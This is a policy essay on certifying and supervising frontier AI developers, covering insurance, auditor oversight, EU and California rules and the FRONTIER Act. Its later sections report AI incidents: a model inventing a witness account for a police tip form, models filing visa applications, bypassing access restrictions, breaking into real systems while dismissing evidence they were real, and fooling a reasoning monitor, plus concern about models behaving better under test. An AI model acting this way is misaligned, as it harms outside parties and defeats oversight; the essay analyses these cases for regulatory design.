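In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurance to resemble cyber insurance, which has mostly failed to make customers safer. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. They judged customers by questionnaires that missed technical details, and hesitated to ask for more because customers might switch to a competitor that asked for less. Premiums therefore depended mainly on a company's size and industry, and better security saved companies little money. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers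 doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept the findings of an investigation out of the written record so that plaintiffs couldn't obtain them, which also prevented everyone else from learning about the attack.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and require precautions such as multi-factor authentication. They can also test a live AI model far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. Even crude premiums would restrain developers somewhat, because a company that deployed more AI would pay more.

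His most striking evidence is about events with almost no precedent. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, that meant one incident every 200 years by the government's estimate and one every four years by the insurers', which turned out to be roughly right.

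This shows that insurers can price a rare event without much data, but nuclear insurers knew what event they were pricing, and their losses were limited. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the industry must pay for a nuclear accident, and commercial insurers have covered only the first part of that amount. AI developers want more cover than the market will sell. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face, over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts describe.

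Whether insurance helps with unanticipated harms depends largely on the wording of the policy. A named-perils policy covers only the dangers it lists, so the insurer has no more reason than a checklist auditor to look for others. An all-risks policy covers everything it doesn't exclude, which gives the insurer a strong reason to look for unexpected harms before it has to pay for them. A law that merely required "insurance" would probably lead insurers to offer named-perils policies and long lists of exclusions, because those are safer to sell. To cover unanticipated harms, the law would have to require all-risks policies and restrict what insurers could exclude.

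Insurers might then refuse to sell coverage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, they limited or stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled until the government intervened. Trout notes that some insurers already exclude AI from ordinary policies. Large technology companies can set up subsidiaries to insure themselves, but these would lack both the independence and the motive to challenge their owners.

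Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Each developer would lose money if another had an accident, so each would want to see how the others behaved. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government could require them to buy insurance and have insurers provide it through a joint pool. American nuclear plants use both arrangements. But there are so few frontier developers that a mutual would have few members to share its losses, and those members would be judging their direct competitors.

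No private arrangement can cover the very largest losses. If an insurer's policy stops at $1 billion, a $500 billion disaster costs it no more than a $1 billion one, so it has no financial reason to prefer precautions that only make a catastrophe less severe. It still has a reason to prevent both, and a stronger one than a named-perils insurer or a careless certifier would have. The government would insure losses above the limit whether or not it had planned to, and it would be wise to demand a say over precautions in return.

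An insurer could also hire the certifier, since it needs somebody to examine the developer. The certifier's client would then be a company that loses money when the certifier misses something. Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance suggests that insurers competing for a handful of valuable customers might settle for a questionnaire instead. The law would therefore have to set a minimum depth for the examination. It would also have to require developers and insurers to report incidents to a public body, which Schwarcz and Wolff consider a better first step than new liability. Without those reports, each insurer would have to learn about a new kind of harm from its own claims.

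## Licensing and supervising certifiers

Somebody has to decide which certifiers are qualified, no matter who hires them, because most people who rely on a certificate can't judge that themselves. Governments often make this decision without writing the technical rules, as OSHA does for the laboratories that test electrical products.

### What a supervisor can do

A government can set an entry test, which checks whether an applicant has qualified staff, enough money, secure computers and no ties to the companies it will examine. Officials can judge most of this from documents and interviews. A certifier that passes has shown that it could do good work, but it may still do poor work.

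The government can also require that it approve a certifier's methods. This takes more technical knowledge than anything else a supervisor does, because somebody has to judge whether the proposed tests would detect the danger, and reassess them whenever the models change. Once the certifier is operating, inspectors can read a sample of its files to see whether the evidence supports the conclusions, or have someone repeat some of its tests.

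A supervisor's last resort is to withdraw a certifier's license, but this threat is weak when there are few certifiers. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice. The firm collapsed, which reduced the number of large international accounting firms from five to four. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. When KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that same year, prosecutors settled instead of going to trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of losing another firm. A country with two or three licensed AI certifiers would have this problem from the start. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients, would be more credible.

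### Comparing certifiers instead of matching their expertise

Governments turn to private certifiers largely because they lack the expertise to examine developers themselves. But an agency that can't tell whether a model is dangerous will also struggle to judge whether a certifier was right to approve it.

The usual reply is that checking work takes less knowledge than doing it. Someone who can't do long division can still notice that two calculators give different answers. An agency could compare certifiers' results, investigate any that look odd, and pay another expert to repeat a sample of the work. Repeat measurements were among the reforms that together led pollution auditors in Gujarat to report much more honestly.

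Sampling works best when there is a lot to sample. If a certifier botches 5% of its audits, the chance that an inspector who picks *n* of them at random will find at least one bad audit is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

An inspector who checks 64 audits has a 96% chance of finding a bad one. But the FRONTIER Act would require only about five developers to have a licensed certifier, with a report on each developer at least every six months, or about ten reports a year across the industry. An inspector who checked two of them would have less than a 10% chance of finding a bad one, and checking all ten would raise that to only about 40%. The inspector would do better to sample test results within each report, because a single assessment may contain thousands.

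Comparing pass rates is also hard with so few developers. If one certifier approves both of its clients and another rejects one of its two, the second may be stricter or may have a worse client.

Comparison becomes much more informative when two certifiers examine the same developer without seeing each other's work. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method works for faults. If one certifier finds *a* problems, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

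*N* = *ab*/*m*.

Suppose two certifiers find 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common. The second certifier found half of the problems the first one found, so it presumably finds about half of all problems. Since it found 15, the total is probably about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. An agency can make this estimate without knowing what the five are, which is a rare advantage in dealing with unanticipated risk.

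However, the method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both certifiers had learned from the same handbook, they might have 14 problems in common instead of 10, and the estimated number of missed problems would fall to almost zero. The estimate also leaves out any problem that neither certifier could find. Someone still has to decide whether two reports describe the same problem and how serious it is.

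So the reply is correct only for laziness and dishonesty, which a government can detect without matching the certifiers' expertise. To find blind spots that all certifiers share, the government needs some experts of its own who examine models directly, though fewer than it would need to examine every developer.

### The overseer of American auditors

American accountants largely supervised one another until the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that oversees public company audits to protect investors (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work and can bar a firm from auditing public companies.

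The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms with more than 100 public companies as clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and look for cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't dealt with them within 12 months. In September, it published the withheld parts of two reports for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a strong incentive to fix problems without embarrassing those that do.

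Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports that the four largest firms had deficiencies in 8% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. Their rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025, Deloitte and Ernst & Young were at 5%, PricewaterhouseCoopers at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates, at 34% and 33%.

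Nobody outside the board can be sure what the fall means. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. It offers three other explanations: better audits, different inspection methods and a more lenient regulator. Ellis (2026) calls the board "defanged" and notes that its leadership was replaced and its budget cut in the past year. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* adds that the results came from a mostly reconstituted board and inspection program.

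Some evidence suggests that audits improved. The Big Four's fault rate had already fallen in 2024, before most of the upheaval, and the rate for all firms had fallen from 46% to 39%. The board also still finds many faults elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a 66% rate for audits of brokerage firms in 2025, down from more than 75%. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world found faults in 35% of the audits they inspected, slightly more than the year before.

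A deficiency rate is informative only if inspectors stay equally strict. The samples are also small, and Deloitte's 5% rate comes from three deficient audits out of 64. Even if inspectors had picked those 64 at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, and they mostly pick audits they consider risky. A supervisor of AI certifiers could make its figures more trustworthy by choosing part of its sample at random and having outsiders repeat a few inspections.

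A regulator that inspects a sample of certifiers' work would also have to keep the sample secret. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. The lists came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired and from a board employee who wanted a job there. KPMG staff reviewed and revised the paperwork on some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating on training exams. Such leaks will be at least as likely in frontier AI because the field has so few specialists.

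The board is a useful model for checking whether a certifier did the work it claims. It is less useful for hazards that the standards don't list, because its inspectors mainly check whether an auditor followed auditing standards. An AI certifier could pass a similar inspection with complete files even if it had looked for the wrong dangers.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it has long let manufacturers' engineers do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing chose and paid them, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

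Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had the authority to examine MCAS closely but knew too little about the software to see the need. It was originally designed to work only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not. By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing.

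Investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing employees had noted in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they treated it as an addition to an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but the FAA did not hear of it.

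Any supervisor with limited staff will concentrate on what is new, and Boeing, the company being supervised, had a large say in what counted as new. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating the review of critical features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how people would react to a failure itself. An AI law could similarly require certifiers to report any behavior they hadn't seen before, even if the developer considered it harmless, and require the supervisor to decide whether it was routine.

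The engineers who checked MCAS worked for Boeing, so the case is stronger evidence against self-certification than against independent certifiers. But an independent certifier can also be slow to report something strange to its supervisor, especially if doing so would delay a client's product. The more work an agency delegates, the less its own staff learn. An agency that supervises AI certifiers should therefore keep examining a few models itself, partly so that its staff can still understand the certifiers' reports.

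### Notified bodies in Europe

A notified body is an organization, usually private, that a European Union country has approved to assess certain products before they go on sale. A national authority examines the applicant, then notifies the European Commission and the other member countries, which can object. Under the EU AI Act, they have two weeks if the applicant has formal accreditation and two months if it doesn't.

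The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. If the Commission doubts a body's competence and the country fails to act, the Commission can withdraw the approval itself. This power is useful because a country might be lenient with its own notified bodies to attract business. Notified bodies also have to tell one another about certificates they refuse or withdraw, which makes it harder for a rejected company to get a certificate from another body.

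A medical device scandal showed Europe that certifiers need close supervision. Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, checked the company's quality system on visits it announced in advance, and employees hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or test the implants, although they had to act on signs of trouble.

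The EU has since required surprise visits, and experts from the Commission and other countries now help assess each notified body for medical devices. But so few bodies had won approval under the stricter rules that in 2023 the EU gave makers of existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates. An AI law that sets a demanding entry test and a short deadline could easily create a similar shortage of certifiers.

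Notified bodies have a fairly small role under the AI Act. Makers of most "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess themselves. A maker of biometric systems needs a notified body if it hasn't fully applied official standards, or if no such standards exist. AI inside a product such as a medical device needs assessment by a notified body if the law on that product already requires it. Notified bodies don't assess general-purpose models, because the Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly.

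The rules for notified bodies took effect in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready.

The rule on biometric systems is promising for unanticipated risk because it requires outside assessment where standards are unfinished. Standards for frontier models are even less complete than those for face recognition, yet the act gives notified bodies no role in assessing these models.

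### California's designation and registration laws

Virginia has chosen to study IVOs first, but California has already legislated. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate some auditors as IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency chooses the IVOs. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, an applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess "the risks posed by an AI system or model", has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it examines.

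Under a June 2026 version of the bill, the agency would have considered whether IVOs could identify "reasonably foreseeable risks". The enacted wording drops that limit, so the agency could favor applicants that are good at finding risks nobody has foreseen, though the law doesn't require it to.

The June version also included a seven-member commission to write standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups should give the state better information, but they also let developers help write the criteria for choosing their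 own examiners.

The law provides for little supervision of an IVO after the agency designates it. The agency's rules on suspension must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. They don't have to cover harm caused by systems the IVO approved. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. It doesn't have to report what it found, so the agency will not routinely receive the information it needs to compare IVOs' results.

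AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join the register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must supply its contact details, any accreditation, a description of at most 500 words, and the standards and procedures it uses. The state doesn't check the quality of any of this, so registration is much weaker than a license.

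Registered auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone who held a position of responsibility in the audited area at the same company during the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the client until they finish. Every report must state which parts of the agreed scope the auditor failed to examine and what evidence it lacked. This is the most useful rule for unlisted hazards, because it shows where one might have been missed. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state.

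The agency can investigate when it receives a complaint, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Complaints may be rare, as they were under New York City's law on hiring tools. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. The auditor's staff might complain, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation, but a supervisor shouldn't depend on their complaints alone.

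Accounting firms can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but accountants did not develop those standards to judge whether an auditor can find strange behavior in an AI model.

California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that even a register, in an earlier version, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Inspecting auditors' work would cost considerably more. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects the state to require more AI audits, which would make the register more important.

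### Licenses under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would impose much closer supervision on certifiers. The July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would make a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for licensing IVOs. In September, the bill was still before two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

An applicant would have to list its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications, and submit a plan for assessing developers, recommending corrections, checking that developers make them, and keeping its methods current. Before granting a license, the official would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

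Taken literally, the second finding is extremely demanding, because nobody currently knows which tests are enough to ensure that a frontier model is acceptably safe. The bill relies on IVOs partly because the government knows less than specialists do. The official could get advice from expert panels, but the bill would set these up for "specific catastrophic risks". A panel on biological weapons, for example, can judge whether a plan deals well with that risk. It would be sensible to add a panel that looks for risks the plan leaves out.

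Revocation depends more on results. The official must revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have lacked acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its license only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry out the remedy. The bill makes no exception for an IVO that searched carefully but missed the weakness.

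This is harsh, but it means the official doesn't have to tell a careful search from a careless one. An IVO that might lose its license over anything it misses has a good reason to keep looking. It also has a reason to fill its reports with every weakness it can think of, in case one later causes trouble. The requirement to recommend an adequate remedy should limit this, because a vague warning wouldn't be enough.

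However, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable dangers. If a model caused a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, the official might conclude that the model's risk mitigation had been acceptable, and the IVO would keep its license. The rule therefore penalizes IVOs for missing familiar hazards in new forms, but perhaps not for missing completely new ones.

The official must revoke a license when an IVO's methods become obsolete, even if no one has been hurt yet. This duty may be the bill's best protection against unforeseen harms, but it works only if the official notices that the methods are obsolete. If models learned to recognize an IVO's tests and behave better during them, the IVO's results would look excellent but be meaningless. To discover this, the official would need skilled staff or a second examiner with different methods.

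The bill would require IVOs and developers to give the official full assessments and supporting material on request. The official could also order an extra assessment, on grounds that include a significant change in risk. If a different IVO did the extra assessment without seeing the first one, the official could compare their findings and estimate how much both had missed.

The official must revoke a license after making certain findings, and so might avoid making them if there were only two IVOs. The bill could reduce this problem by letting the official limit a license to certain kinds of risk instead of revoking it. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report to Congress would also count the IVOs and assess whether they could meet demand, so Congress would at least know if the industry depended on too few.

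The licensing rules also do not cover the auditors who would check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. These auditors must have "demonstrated competence", but no official has to approve them. Illinois takes much the same approach to the auditors its new law requires.

### The constitutional objection to private regulators

Some supporters of private certification want an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this raises a constitutional problem. Congress generally can't give private parties unsupervised power to coerce others. In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

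FINRA can expel a broker, which usually ends the broker's business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could withhold a required certificate would have similar power over developers, with billions of dollars at stake.

A government agency could review the private body's decisions, but the more closely it supervises, the more the private body will acquire the delays it was meant to avoid. The Cato essay argues that this has already happened in finance. In the 1930s the SEC largely let stock exchanges govern themselves and kept its own powers in reserve. Congress expanded the SEC's control in 1975, after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short. FINRA still does most of the daily work, but the federal government increasingly decides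 how that work is done.

Supporters can reply that the courts allow private bodies to take part as long as they don't have the final say. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal fund for telephone and internet service even though a private company calculates how much carriers must contribute, because the company is subordinate to a federal agency. The Court's 2010 ruling on the accounting board is also somewhat reassuring, since it made board members easier to remove but let the board continue. The comparison isn't exact, because the parties in that case agreed that the board counted as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

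The objection is also much stronger against some AI schemes than others. It barely affects California's IVOs, since no developer has to hire one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to hire IVOs, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market is more vulnerable to it, because developers would have to obey private regulators that choose their own methods. Hadfield and Clark could reply that the government would license those regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, but an American court would probably also want developers to be able to appeal to a public official.

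The Cato essay would divide the work among several specialized private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows its field. For instance, the government's cybersecurity agency might supervise a body for cybersecurity, and the health department one for biological risks. The private bodies would develop tests and examine models. Agencies would compare the bodies' performance and step in when one repeatedly missed significant risks. An agency would either make any decision to fine a developer or block a release, or promptly and independently review that decision before it took effect. To limit delays, the law would set deadlines and specify in advance whether a developer could release its model with extra safeguards during an appeal.

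This division is sensible for risks that fit an existing agency. A new kind of harm may not fit any agency, and each could reasonably assume it was another's job. The hoverboard fires were easier to assign because the CPSC was responsible for consumer products in general. The Cato essay suggests that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation should keep the agencies informed about new risks and set minimum requirements for all the private bodies. Congress could also make the center responsible for any harm that no other agency covers, and let it order an examination before anyone has decided which field the harm belongs to.

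## Acting on new harms: withdrawal, enforcement and liability

A certificate reflects what the certifier knew when issuing it. If the system later fails in a way nobody anticipated, the certificate stays valid until someone notices, reports the problem and gets the system examined again. The developer then has to correct the fault. The certifier may suspend the certificate in the meantime or withdraw it permanently, and the standard-setter should revise the standard so that certifiers check other systems for the same fault. Most of the people who could take these steps would lose money or reputation by doing so.

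### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026, show where delays arise. In July, the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide that included a police tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It then submitted the form.

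Anthropic's instructions were in effect a checklist that omitted this harm. They forbade the model to log in to sites, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on government websites. Models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee. Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that an Anthropic model also filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic considers the real-world effects to be minimal in the cases it found.

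A month earlier, Anthropic had published an analysis of four more serious incidents, in which models broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When Anthropic found it | When the affected body heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By September 9 |
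| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 |
| False homicide tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 or 8 |

### Why detection took so long

If Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on October 7, they heard about it 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days. Faster detection would have shortened it far more and might have prevented other incidents, since the visa application in May came about three months before the 19 in August.

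The police had little chance of noticing the false tip on their own. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was labelled as spam and never reached them, and that they found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

Periodic certification would not have helped much either. If a certifier visits every six months, an incident waits three months on average for the next visit, and the certifier still has to find it. One who reads a random 1% of a company's logs has a 1% chance of reading the log with the false tip. For the 20 visa applications, assuming each was in a separate log, the chance of seeing at least one is

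1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The company needs software that scans every log, and the certifier should test how well it works. A certifier could plant a fake incident and measure how long the company takes to notice, much as Kolt proposes hiding flaws for bounty hunters to find. A standard could then require detection within, say, a week, without naming the kinds of incident. This would improve on ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company decide what to monitor.

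Scanning can still miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the January break-in. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling records to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is one example, but it suggests that outside examination can help before the examiner has read anything, because the company has to check that its records are complete.

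A certifier could also have prevented the false tip by reading the instructions beforehand and asking what else a model can do on a web page. A broader rule against a model sending or changing anything on a site without the site owner's permission would have covered the tip, the visa applications and the server commands. But the model was doing internal work, not serving customers, so only a certifier examining the whole company would have seen those instructions.

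### Reporting an incident

The developer usually learns of an incident first and has the most to lose by reporting it. A report can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and new rules, while an unreported incident may never become public. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google says the model stopped each time. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its own cases, although the police called the delay "unacceptable".

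A certifier that finds an incident has less reason to keep quiet than the developer does, but it may fear losing a client. It should therefore have a duty to tell a public body as well as the developer, and every contract should set out that duty in standard wording so that a developer can't negotiate it away. If the developer hasn't told the people affected within a few days, the certifier should have to tell them.

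Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to the government. The bill lists four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false tip doesn't clearly fit any of these. "Loss of control" might cover it, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, and Anthropic could say that the model was performing its assigned task. Haiku is also Anthropic's line of small models, so it may fall below the bill's computing threshold.

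The 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they would never start for a developer that never checks its logs. The bill would partly address this by also letting members of the public send confidential reports. Outside reports can reveal problems that a developer has missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained improper access to its models. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the same day.

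The White House now demands more than the bill would. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". The demand is broad enough to cover a false police tip, but Curi and colleagues note that the statement left out how the government would enforce it and what the penalties would be. It also doesn't define an incident, so a company could decide in good faith that a strange but harmless action doesn't count, even though such actions are often the earliest warning of an unlisted hazard.

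### Re-examining and correcting the system

A certifier has a conflict of interest when it re-examines a system it approved, because it may find that it missed something. It will be tempted to accept an explanation that leaves the original approval intact.

Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins was too generous to its models. On July 30, it described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures. A misconfigured test had left the internet accessible, and the models apparently believed they were attacking simulated targets. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that misalignment also played a part. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

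Researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, though it made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A certifier that had accepted the first explanation would have asked only for better network isolation.

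METR agreed to investigate independently for eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff. METR and Anthropic can extend the investigation if both agree, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. In a certification scheme, the examiner should decide when the investigation is finished, so that it doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Someone other than the original certifier should investigate serious incidents.

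Only the developer can retrain a model or rebuild its test systems, so it largely controls how a problem is corrected. It may prefer a quick fix for the known incident. In Anthropic's tests, tools it had built blocked every case in its October report. That is reassuring about those cases, but the tests didn't cover others. Anthropic also found that a monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

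A certifier would then have to decide how much improvement is enough to restore a developer's certificate, and no standard sets that threshold. In a rebuilt version of a faulty cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. That rate is much lower but still high, although Anthropic warns that uncertainty about the setup makes the figures hard to interpret.

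### Suspending a certificate

A certifier that withdraws a certificate may lose the client, and it publicly admits that its earlier approval was wrong. In the earlier example of a certifier with five equal clients, losing one costs $1.8 million. It faces no penalty for waiting unless someone discovers that it knew about the problem, so it has an incentive to prolong its investigation.

Automatic suspension would reduce this temptation. A certificate could lapse 30 days after a serious incident unless an examiner has explained the incident and tested the fix. The certifier would then have to justify restoring the certificate rather than withdrawing it. Developers might respond by reporting fewer incidents, so failing to report would have to carry a heavier penalty than the incident itself.

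Suspension can also be too broad to use. If a hospital and a bank rely on a certified model, a complete suspension could disrupt both because of a fault that affects neither. Anthropic responded more narrowly to its own incidents, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. If a certificate listed uses separately, a certifier could suspend one, such as unsupervised work on the web, and leave the rest in force. Certifiers and officials would probably use this limited power more readily.

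Even a complete suspension has little effect if nobody requires the certificate. A California developer that lost its voluntary certificate could keep selling its model, though its defense in court would be slightly weaker.

### The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and emergency orders

An IVO, the bill's licensed certifier, would write assessment reports instead of issuing certificates, so it would have nothing to withdraw. It would have to send the government and the developer a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, that its recommended corrections were no longer adequate, or that something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate.

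The developer would have seven days to respond with a plan, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion of the plan. The developer would have to send both the plan and the opinion to the government within 21 days of receiving the report. The government might not receive a plan until four weeks after the IVO's decision, though it would know about the problem after the first week.

During that time, the developer could keep using and selling the model. It could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond, but the bill sets no specific fine for responding that it will do nothing. The government would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could close this gap. The IVO could also delay the process by putting off its decision, since the seven days start only once it decides. A better rule would require the IVO to report a serious unanswered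 question within a week of first raising it.

If an IVO found that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Only the Secretary, not the IVO, could issue an emergency order restricting the model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if there was no time. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it as long as the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

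Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any model that a developer later trained largely on its outputs. This provision is well suited to unforeseen faults because a ban on the original model alone might not contain them. Researchers have shown that a misaligned model can pass on its misalignment through number sequences that look harmless.

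But an order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the danger, and at a hearing the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The order would also have to concern a catastrophic risk, which under the bill must be foreseeable. If a model did something alarming and unexplained, the risk might not meet this test until someone worked out what the behavior could lead to. An approval regulator, like the one for new drugs, would not have to wait for that.

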